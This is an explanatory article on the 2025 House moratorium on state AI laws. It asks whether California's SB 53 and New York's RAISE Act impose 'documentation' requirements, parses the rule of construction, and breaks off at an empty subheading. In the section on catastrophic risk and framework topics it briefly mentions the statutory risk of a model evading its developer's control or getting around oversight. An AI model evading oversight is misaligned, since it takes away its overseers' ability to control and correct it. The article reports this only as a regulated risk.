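# Published AI safety frameworks as a "documentation requirement" under the 2025 House moratorium

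## The House moratorium and the two state laws

The House moratorium was a provision of the 2025 federal budget bill that would have barred US states and local governments from enforcing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 May 2025 as Section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate removed it on 1 July, so it never became law and no court interpreted it. A second paragraph, headed "rule of construction", would have exempted some state laws. One condition was that the law impose no "substantive" requirement on AI from a list that covered design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees and ended with "or other requirement".

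"Documentation" is the word in that list most relevant to two state laws on the most advanced AI models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Both require large AI companies to write and publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models, and a transparency report, which accompanies a new frontier model. A company meets these duties by producing documents. If that makes them documentation requirements, no state could have enforced the core of either law for a decade. If "documentation" means something narrower, such as the technical records that engineers keep about a system, a state's lawyers could have argued that the moratorium didn't cover these duties, but the argument would have been weak because the list also includes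 "or other requirement".

### Express preemption and rules of construction

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, describes two kinds of preemption. In express preemption, Congress states which state laws are displaced. In implied preemption, a court infers displacement from the structure and purpose of a federal scheme, either because federal regulation fills the whole field or because the state law conflicts with federal law.

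The House moratorium was an express preemption provision and very little else. It set no federal safety rules for AI developers with which a state law could have conflicted. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that Congress would have halted state regulation and put nothing in its place. Because of this gap, a court interpreting the provision would have had little to work with besides its text.

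In such cases the Supreme Court looks for Congress's purpose, starting with the text, so one word can settle which claims survive. Adkins and colleagues give a railway example. A federal statute lets states regulate rail safety until the federal government issues a rule "covering the subject matter". In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993) the Court read "covering" as narrower than "related to", a phrase common in other preemption clauses. Federal speed limits covered train speed, so they blocked a claim that a train had been going too fast. Federal rules on crossings did not cover the adequacy of the warning devices at the crossing in question, so the claim about those devices went ahead.

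A rule of construction is an instruction to courts about how to read another part of the same statute. The one in the House moratorium began by providing that the ban "may not be construed to prohibit the enforcement of" certain laws. It closely resembles a savings clause, a provision that shields some state laws from preemption. Courts generally give effect to the plain words of such provisions, according to Adkins and colleagues, and a savings clause can also change how they read the ban it accompanies. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court thought a car-safety preemption clause could be read to cover ordinary injury suits, but rejected that reading because it would have left the statute's savings clause without effect. The case law is thin, though, and depends on the exact wording of each statute. The House moratorium lists the requirements in the saving paragraph rather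 than in the ban itself, which makes the logic harder to follow than it first appears.

Where the moratorium's text was ambiguous, states could have invoked the "presumption against preemption", under which federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. The R Street Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the moratorium, raised the presumption in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* and suggested that ambiguous language might lead courts to read the moratorium as covering only laws with AI as their direct subject. That reading would not have helped SB 53 or the RAISE Act much, since AI is their direct subject. The presumption is also weaker than it was. In a 2016 decision the Supreme Court suggested that it does not apply to express preemption. Several federal appeals courts have followed that view, while one still applies the presumption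 in areas that states have historically regulated.

### From committee text to Senate vote

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a moratorium in May 2024 as a "learning period" for AI regulation, modeled on the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). On 11 May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text that contained a ten-year moratorium. The committee's *Committee Print* (2025) already listed "documentation" among its requirements, and the list did not change before the House vote.

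The committee took up the text on 13 May and worked through the night. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, which failed by 24 votes to 29. The committee then approved the communications part of the bill, including the moratorium, by 29 to 24, according to the action sheet for its *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Hendrix puts the approval early on Wednesday 14 May. In the debate, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that regulating AI was Congress's job and added, "No one wants this to go on for ten years." Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, pointed to state laws against harms that had no clear federal protection.

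The drafters changed the moratorium before the floor vote, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The ban now applied to state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and a new exception spared provisions that carry a criminal penalty. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, with one member voting present. All the votes in favor came from Republicans, while two Republicans and all 212 voting Democrats voted against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), which files the overnight session under the previous legislative day.

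That vote was on an entire tax and spending bill, so it is poor evidence of what members understood any single word in Section 43201(c) to mean. Hung found no substantive committee report and only fragments of floor debate. A judge would therefore have found almost nothing outside the statute about the intended meaning of "documentation".

On 5 June, the Senate Commerce Committee released a revised version of the House text that made the ten-year ban a condition of federal broadband money, and on 21 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this could stay in a budget bill, according to the timeline in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Accounts of later revisions differ. The Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the version before the Senate would have withheld only a new $500 million fund from states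 that regulate AI. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued that the language released on 25 June still put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. The amendment removed the Senate's own funding condition, and senators never voted on the flat ban that the House had passed. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

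### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, and large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework. No equivalent law covers companies whose products are dangerous in other ways, or software that does similar work without AI. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil actions, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

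The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was rather different from California's law. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for training, and prohibited them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state has since amended the Act to be much closer to California's. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the same requirements for safety frameworks from large frontier developers and transparency reports from all frontier developers. Like SB 53, the Act covers only AI developers and relies on civil penalties. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for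 later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

As of December 2026, the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has been preparing to enforce it. In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office, and on 10 November the office opened a registration portal for large developers. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

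These laws single out AI, while the House moratorium's rule of construction allowed for generally applicable laws, which treat comparable non-AI systems the same way. The laws impose civil penalties, while the exception the House added in May was for criminal penalties.

### Laws that came after the ban

Neither law existed when the House voted. The RAISE Act passed the state legislature some weeks later, while U.S. senators were still rewriting the moratorium. SB 53 was a pending bill throughout. Its main author, State Senator Scott Wiener, proposed the amendments that expanded its transparency requirements in the week of 10 July, after the moratorium had failed (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). So the House members who voted on the word "documentation" cannot have been considering either state's finished publication duties. Whether the moratorium's text would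 have blocked those duties is a hypothetical question.

The text does reach laws of that date. In the bill as the U.S. House of Representatives passed it, no state "may enforce, during the 10-year period" after enactment, "any law or regulation" of the kind described. The ten years limit the enforcement; nothing limits the age of the law. Thierer defended the plan as a moratorium on new state enactments that would leave existing law alone. The wording is broader than that, since it contains no exception for AI laws already on the books, and it is also narrower in one respect, since states could have gone on legislating. Cantwell (2025) made the second point in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*: the ban preempted enforcement, not passage, though she doubted that states would bother to adopt laws they could not enforce. Hung likewise concludes that the ban would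 have cut off old and new laws together. (Hung's article needs some care on the details. It quotes the committee wording, and it discusses terms such as "covered entity" and "supersede" that are in neither the committee's version nor the House's.)

If the House moratorium had stayed in the bill that the president signed on 4 July 2025, it would have run until July 2035. SB 53 would have taken effect about six months into the ban, and the RAISE Act about eighteen months in. Both laws could have remained in the statute books, and companies could have kept publishing frameworks voluntarily, as some leading ones did before any state required it. But if the ban covered the publication duties, the attorneys general of California and New York could not have sued over a missing framework until the ban expired.

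### Preemption after July 2025

On 16 September 2025, about eleven weeks after the 99 to 1 vote, a House Republican introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which included a new temporary moratorium on state laws that restrict AI. In November House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), a report by the think tank Center for American Progress. President Trump called that month for a single federal standard in place of fifty state regimes and followed with an executive order in December. On 9 January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force has to argue from the Constitution and existing federal law, which is harder than relying on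 a statute that expressly bars enforcement. Only Congress can pass such a statute, and in June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described another bill as "the latest attempt at federal preemption".

Anyone drafting such a bill must now deal with publication duties that are law in two states. Illinois will join them in 2027 with its own frontier AI act. The drafter can displace those duties, spare them or replace them with a federal version, and one ready-made way to write the clause is to reuse the 2025 list of forbidden requirements, which includes "documentation". People still disagree publicly about what that list covered. During the 2026 election campaign, Center for American Progress Action cited the moratorium against Republicans who were running on local control of data centers, in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* (2026).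 One of its examples was a Pennsylvania law of July 2026 that makes data centers report their energy and water use. The group, which opposed the moratorium, concluded that the state probably could not have enforced those reporting duties, because they were substantive documentation requirements.

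## How the moratorium's text sorts state laws

The listed requirements, including "documentation", appear in the rule of construction, not in the ban itself, so a documentation requirement alone does not make a state law unenforceable. It rules out one possible exception to the ban, and whether the law can still be enforced depends on how the conditions in the rule of construction combine. Lawyers who read the paragraph in May and June 2025 disagreed about this, mostly over how to read a single "and".

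### The ban

Paragraph (1) of the moratorium in *H.R. 1*, as the US House passed it, bars states and their political subdivisions from enforcing certain laws of their own for ten years. The ban covers any such law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that have "entered into interstate commerce".

The drafters added much of this wording just before the floor vote. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's print and the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* (2025), as reported to the full chamber, used only the verb "regulating". They had no condition about interstate commerce and did not limit the ban to a state's own laws.

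The longer verb phrase is broader on its face. A state could have argued that "regulating" alone meant comprehensive control of a technology, such as a licensing scheme. It would have had more trouble arguing that a law against one use of AI was not "restricting" AI. The other two changes narrow the ban. Because the ban covers only a state's own laws, attorneys general could still have enforced federal statutes that give them that power. A chatbot on sale across the country has plainly entered interstate commerce, but a model that a company is still training, or uses only internally, may not have. The section does not define what it means to enter interstate commerce.

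The moratorium defines the three things that states may not regulate. An AI model is "a software component of an information system" that uses AI technology to produce outputs from inputs, which fits any frontier model. An AI system is any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs at least partly on AI. The committee's list also included "software" and "application". The House dropped both, but this makes no difference to frontier models because the definition of a model already covers software. An automated decision system is a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

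These definitions are broad. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from eight contributors the day after the House vote. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who defended the moratorium, conceded that its definition of AI arguably covered advanced spreadsheets and databases, but he thought the only question that mattered was whether a state law singled out AI. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who opposed the moratorium, struggled to imagine any law touching on AI or automated decisions that it wouldn't cover. One of his examples was a local school board rule against students writing their papers with chatbots.

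The bill named no federal agency to enforce the ban. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, examined the words "may enforce" in a later Senate version and concluded that private parties could probably rely on them in court. They compared the wording to similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act, under which courts have let private parties sue to stop states from enforcing preempted laws, as in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). The argument is at least as strong for the House text, because it had no funding penalty that could have served as the remedy instead. A developer facing a state enforcement action could therefore probably have asked a court to block it.

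### The rule of construction as logic

Paragraph (2), the rule of construction, spares two groups of state law. To belong to the main group, a law has to do with these conditions:

- **Easing.** The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal impediments to AI or help its deployment or operation, or else to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and reporting in a way that helps people adopt AI.
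- **Requirements.** The law places no "substantive" requirement from the list on AI models or systems. The list covers design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability, taxes and fees, and ends with "other requirement". There are two exceptions. One is for a requirement "imposed under Federal law". The other is for a requirement in a generally applicable law that applies "in the same manner" to non-AI systems with comparable functions.
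- **Fees.** The law imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs, and treats AI systems like other systems that do comparable work.

The smaller group consists of any provision of a law "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty".

Four letters make the structure easier to see. Let P mean that the law's primary purpose and effect is to ease AI deployment. R means that the law imposes a listed requirement that neither exception covers, and F that it imposes an improper fee or bond. C means that breach carries a criminal penalty. The drafters put a semicolon after the easing condition, "and" before the fee condition, and "or" before the criminal-penalty clause. As punctuated, then, the rule of construction spares a law if

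(P and not R and not F) or C.

R already allows for the exceptions. For example, R is false for an ordinary consumer fraud statute because it imposes the same requirements on companies that sell AI as on companies that sell anything else.

The requirements condition concerns requirements "on" AI models and systems, which has to include duties that state laws impose on companies because of their models. The condition's list includes taxes and civil liability, and software does not pay taxes or face civil liability. A tax "on" a model therefore has to mean a tax on somebody because of the model, and the same goes for documentation. A developer's opponent in court might have argued that a duty on a company is not a requirement on a model, but that reading does not fit the list.

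The text is less clear about whether a state law must pass the test as a whole or provision by provision. The main group consists of laws and regulations, while the criminal-penalty clause applies to "any provision". Read strictly, this difference in wording suggests that a long privacy statute would lose all its protection if it contained one AI-specific rule. Commentators generally assumed a narrower effect. Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, expected states to lose the parts of their privacy laws that deal with automated decisions and keep the rest, if courts could sever the two. The R Street Institute also thought that an AI-specific addition to a general privacy law might be blocked while the general law remained in force.

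### Three readings of "and"

Everyone agrees on the "or" before the criminal-penalty clause. The dispute is about the conditions before it, and there are three ways to combine them:

- The "and" reading takes the punctuation literally: (P and not R and not F) or C.
- The "or" reading makes each condition a separate exemption: P or not R or not F or C.
- The middle reading makes the easing and requirements conditions alternatives and applies the fee condition to both: ((P or not R) and not F) or C.

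In lists of exemptions, "and" often means "or". A museum that gives free entry to children, students and pensioners lets in free anyone who belongs to one of those groups. But if it gives free entry to any visitor who is under 18, lives nearby and has booked, the visitor must meet all three conditions. The House text looks more like the second example, since the words "any law or regulation that" appear once and the conditions follow. However, the text is not carefully drafted, because read straight through, the clause refers ungrammatically to a law "that the primary purpose and effect of which" is to ease deployment.

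In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court split 6 to 3 over the meaning of "and" in a list of conditions in a sentencing statute. The majority found that grammar alone allowed two readings, and it relied on context, including the fact that one reading would have made an item in the list superfluous. That test is also useful for reading the moratorium.

Under the "and" reading, a law would have to ease AI deployment to have any chance of protection, so a law with some other purpose would fail before a court reached the listed requirements. The exception for generally applicable laws would then help only a law that both treated AI and other technology alike and was mainly intended to promote AI. For example, a state might speed up approval of all diagnostic software chiefly to get AI tools into clinics. But there can't be many such laws, and it would be strange to write the longest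 exception in the paragraph for them.

The fee condition has a similar problem. Suppose a state gives AI companies a faster permit and charges them the same cost-based fee as makers of comparable software. The fee condition expressly allows that charge. But "fee" is also one of the listed requirements, and neither exception covers a fee that comes from a law about AI. On the "and" reading, the law therefore loses its protection.

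The "or" reading fails the test even more clearly. Most laws charge no fee. If the absence of an improper fee were enough by itself, the rule of construction would protect a state law that set design standards for every AI model or prohibited AI models altogether. The ten-year ban would reach only laws that did not ease deployment, imposed a listed requirement and also charged an improper fee. Nobody on either side of the debate thought the House had passed a ban that narrow.

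On the middle reading, every condition has an effect. The easing condition protects laws that promote AI, and the requirements condition protects neutral laws as well as laws that impose no requirements on AI. The fee condition stops a state from overcharging under either condition, which also explains why fees appear twice. The weakness of this reading is that the House listed the conditions without grouping easing and requirements together or setting fees apart. A court would have to read the semicolon after the easing condition as "or" and the next connective as "and".

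The choice of reading matters for publication duties because a law that makes developers publish safety documents does not have the primary purpose and effect of easing deployment. Whatever "documentation" means, the rule of construction does not protect such a law on the "and" reading, but does protect it on the "or" reading as long as there is no improper fee. The meaning of "documentation" can decide whether the law qualifies only on the middle reading.

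### How lawyers and legislators read it

Most published guides presented the conditions as separate exceptions. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer's guide for the R Street Institute listed four, any of which would let a state keep enforcing its law. They called the requirements condition "crucial" because it suggested that general consumer protection law could still apply to AI. *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, by the lobbying and policy-tracking firm MultiState, also listed four exemptions. *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, combined the two easing purposes and so counted three. Zweifel-Keegan, working from the committee's text, complained of "double-negative nested exceptions to exceptions" and also treated the absence of a fee as a separate exemption.

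Taken literally, these lists give the "or" reading, but in practice MultiState and Frazier and Thierer used something close to the middle reading. MultiState put laws requiring chatbots to make disclosures to consumers among those the moratorium would almost certainly prohibit. Such a law need not impose a fee, so it would be allowed on the "or" reading. Frazier and Thierer expected the moratorium to block a rule that required only AI companies to carry out impact assessments, and they did not suggest that the absence of a fee would exempt it.

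The accounts by MultiState and McDermott Will & Emery omit or misstate some details of the bill. MultiState left out the criminal-penalty clause and listed AI-specific fraud crimes among the laws that seemed likely to be blocked, although the House text would have protected them. McDermott Will & Emery read the words about removing legal impediments as the purpose of the federal initiative, but in the bill those words describe state laws that the ban would spare.

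Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued for the "and" reading in the comments that Hendrix collected. He said that "and" ordinarily means a law must satisfy all the conditions. Civil rights, privacy and tort laws can easily treat AI like other technology, but few of them exist to remove barriers to AI, so they might not qualify. One Representative had told critics at a hearing to "read the freaking bill", insisting that it would not affect consumer protection law. Venzke replied that courts would follow the plain meaning of the text, not what its supporters said in committee. He added that the House had revised the moratorium in several places but kept the "and", which suggested a deliberate choice.

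One of those revisions makes this last point stronger than Venzke's comment did. In the committee's print, removing legal impediments and streamlining procedures were separate conditions in a list of four joined by "and", so on a strict reading a law had to do both to qualify. The House merged the two into one condition with "or". So somebody had checked the connectives in this paragraph and fixed one that demanded too much. A textualist judge would be more likely to conclude from this that the drafters meant the "and" a few lines further down than that they missed the same fault there, though an oversight is possible.

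The moratorium's supporters consistently said that neutral laws would stay in force. Thierer and Chilson both said so to Hendrix. Jake Karr of New York University, who called the section "a bad law", also thought it "would seem to" exempt generally applicable laws. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz maintained that laws not specific to technology would be unaffected, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). The committee's summary of its version, as PYMNTS quoted it, described laws with an easing purpose as outside the pause. None of this is strong evidence about the House text, because Cruz and the Senate committee were describing their own drafts and the supporters in the House were defending a bill. But it shows that few supporters thought the moratorium would suspend fraud law for AI companies.

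### What the Senate's redrafting suggests

TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the Senate's first version, which the Commerce Committee released on 5 June. That version kept the problem of having "and" before the last of three conditions, but it fixed the broken grammar and added "a body of common law" as an example of a generally applicable law. The example is hard to reconcile with the "and" reading, under which it could never have had any effect, because the common law of negligence and contract does not have easing AI deployment as its primary purpose. The Senate text also had no criminal-penalty clause.

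A later draft, the US Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, rearranged the paragraph. It protected a law that imposed no improper fee and either had an easing purpose or imposed no listed requirement outside the exceptions. This is the middle reading, with its own lettering and an explicit "or". In *The AI Moratorium*, published on 29 June, Arnold and Bullock (2025) read the draft as an attempt to satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and on child sexual abuse material. They listed the new structure among the "less significant changes" and thought it was probably meant to clarify that the fee condition applied to both routes. In their view, generally applicable laws had been exempt all along.

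If the restructuring only clarified the provision, the House text probably meant the same thing. A developer's lawyer could have used the same history to argue the opposite, because the Senate drafters needed an "or" to reach the middle reading and the House text doesn't have one. A draft from one chamber is limited evidence of what the other chamber meant a month earlier, and the Senate removed the whole provision two days after Arnold and Bullock wrote. The redrafting does show that experienced drafters chose the middle version once they looked closely at the structure.

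### What counts as "regulating" AI

A law that fails the rule of construction may still be enforceable, because the rule only exempts laws from the ban. Paragraph (1) bars enforcement of such a law only if it is "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems. A state income tax law, for example, does not ease AI deployment, but it does not regulate AI models merely because AI developers pay the tax.

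The section does not define "regulating". Frazier and Thierer compared several definitions, including one from *Black's Law Dictionary* about controlling something by rule or restriction. They also cited the legal scholar Barak Orbach, who has pointed out that regulation often enables or adjusts an activity without restricting it. They left open whether the moratorium would cover voluntary schemes or general laws that affect AI only incidentally.

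Venzke read "regulating" broadly, so that privacy and tort law regulate AI without singling it out, just as a speed limit regulates cars, trucks and bicycles. Under Chilson's much narrower test, a law regulates AI only if it singles AI out. The exception for generally applicable laws supports Venzke's reading, since there would be little reason to exempt neutral laws from a ban that never reached them. But if "regulating" is read broadly and "and" literally, the moratorium stops states from enforcing ordinary fraud and privacy law against AI companies until 2035. A judge who found that implausible could avoid it by adopting the middle reading or by reading "regulating" more narrowly. McDermott Will & Emery expected courts to lean toward a narrow interpretation, because the moratorium would displace state law.

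The listed requirements help show what the ban covers at a minimum. Frazier and Thierer thought the ban would likely cover at least laws that set specific standards for AI design, performance, data handling or documentation, or that impose liability, taxes or fees specifically on AI. The inference is sound, though not logically certain, because the list describes what makes a law lose an exemption, and the ban might not have covered that law anyway. Still, the drafters are unlikely to have denied the exemption to laws with documentation requirements unless they thought the ban could cover such laws.

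On the "and" reading, the word "documentation" cannot help an AI-specific publication law qualify for protection, but it still bears on whether the law regulates AI at all. A state could have argued that "otherwise regulating" should be read in light of the words before it, and that a duty to publish a document neither limits nor restricts a model. The developer would have pointed to paragraph (2), which lists documentation with design and performance among the things a state may not require. The more narrowly "documentation" is read, the weaker that reply becomes, although the developer could still have relied on "or other requirement".

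### Four invented laws

The table applies the three readings to four hypothetical state laws. None of them charges a fee or carries a criminal penalty, so F and C are false for all four. "Protected" means that the rule of construction exempts the law from the ban. "Unprotected" means that the ban applies if the law also regulates AI models or systems.

| Invented law | P: eases AI deployment? | R: listed requirement outside the exceptions? | "And" reading | "Or" reading | Middle reading |
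|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI permitting shortcut:** the state must decide within 30 days on permits for AI tools in hospitals | Yes | No | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| **Neutral fraud law:** no business may deceive customers, with or without AI | No | No, because it treats comparable non-AI systems in the same way | Unprotected | Protected | Protected |
| **Voluntary AI registry:** developers may list their models on a public website if they wish | No | No, because it requires nothing | Unprotected | Protected | Protected |
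| **Duty to publish AI test results:** developers must post the results of safety tests on their models | No | Depends on "documentation" and "other requirement" | Unprotected | Protected | Protected only if R is false |

The permitting shortcut is the kind of law the drafters most obviously wanted to keep, and it survives on every reading. The fraud law shows why the dispute over "and" matters to everyone outside the AI industry. If "and" is read literally, no exception protects the fraud law, and a state could enforce it against an AI company only by persuading a court that a neutral law does not "regulate" AI.

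Like the fraud law, the registry fails the "and" reading because easing deployment is not its primary purpose. The registry exists primarily to inform the public. Failing that reading would probably not have mattered, because the ban prohibits enforcement and a state has nothing to enforce against a company that declines to join a voluntary list.

The duty to publish test results is the only one of the four whose survival depends on the listed requirements, and only under the middle reading. It is also the closest to what California and New York now require. Because it applies only to AI, a state could not have defended it as a neutral law. Under the literal text, the state would have had to argue that compulsory publication does not regulate a model. Under the middle reading, it could also have argued that the duty was not a listed requirement, but it would have had to show that neither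 "documentation" nor the catch-all at the end of the list covered it.

If the legislature made failure to publish a crime, the criminal-penalty clause would protect the duty to publish on all three readings. The clause's phrase "to the extent that" might save the whole provision, including civil suits to enforce it, or only the criminal prosecution. Either way, the duty would have been more likely to survive the moratorium if a state backed it with criminal penalties rather than civil fines.

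## What California and New York require developers to write and publish

The documentation duties in California and New York run to several pages. Developers must post most of the documents on a public website, but they must send some to a state office and need only keep others on file.

Under current law, these documents concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's chart for the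 Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the two states' definitions are identical. They do not cover biased hiring software or defamatory chatbots.

### California's safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added new chapters to the state's business and labor codes and a section to its government code. Nearly all the publication duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Subdivision (a) gives large frontier developers four duties: they must write a frontier AI framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it prominently on their websites. The duties to write and publish produce a document, while the duties to implement and comply with it govern the company's conduct and raise a separate question. Section 22757.11(g) defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing,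 assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, which the statute numbers (a)(1) to (a)(10):

1. Building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments.
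4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report.
7. Securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against tampering and theft.
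8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list sets the topics a developer must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. For example, a developer has to explain how it sets its thresholds, but the section doesn't say how high or low they should be. Gluck points out that neither state explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves it unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the California bill passed, described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor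 Newsom had vetoed the year before.

How much detail a framework needs is still an open question. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists it among the choices California has to make in implementing the law. According to the report, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. Those bodies would have little to check if a framework were vague.

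Subdivision (b)(1) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If the developer makes a material modification, (b)(2) requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that raised a danger threshold because its latest model had crossed the old one would therefore have to publicly justify the change.

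Subdivision (f) lets a developer redact any document it publishes under the section to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the section's only express record-keeping rule, and it gives a developer that publishes its framework in full nothing to retain.

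### California's transparency report

The transparency report is about one model at a time. Under subdivision (c)(1), every frontier developer, large or not, must publish one on its website before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic contents are modest:

- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact the developer
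- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use

A company would put most of this on a product page anyway. The safety content comes from subdivision (c)(2), which applies only to large frontier developers. (Gluck's chart omits the word "large" here, but the statute includes it.) These developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they conducted under their framework, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took to fulfill the framework for that model.

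A large developer's own framework partly determines what it has to report. If the framework commits the company to assess its models for cyberattack risk, the report for the next model has to summarize that assessment. A company that commits to fewer assessments has fewer to summarize. The company also has some control over when a report is due, because topic (a)(6) requires it to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need one.

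Under (c)(3), a developer can comply with the law by putting the required information in a system card or model card. AI companies already publish these cards with their main releases, describing how they tested a model and what they found. The law's next paragraph encourages, but expressly does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

In this law, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that uses a powerful model only in-house therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for it. Subdivision (d) partly fills this gap by requiring a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.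 Gluck's commentary describes these summaries as published, but the statute requires the developer to "transmit" them to the state.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature has passed two quite different texts under the name RAISE Act. PolicyRisk's bill history, *New York S 6953*, dates the original print to 27 March 2025. The text changed on 3 June and again on 9 June, and the state Senate passed it on 12 June. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after she and lawmakers negotiated a "chapter amendment", a second bill that rewrites the first. The amendment appeared on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one, so the codified law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and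 Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), contains only the new article.

When the US House voted on the moratorium on 22 May 2025, only the March print of the New York bill existed. The legislature passed a later version on 12 June, nineteen days before the US Senate struck the moratorium on 1 July. The version that companies will have to follow came six months later.

#### The bill of June 2025

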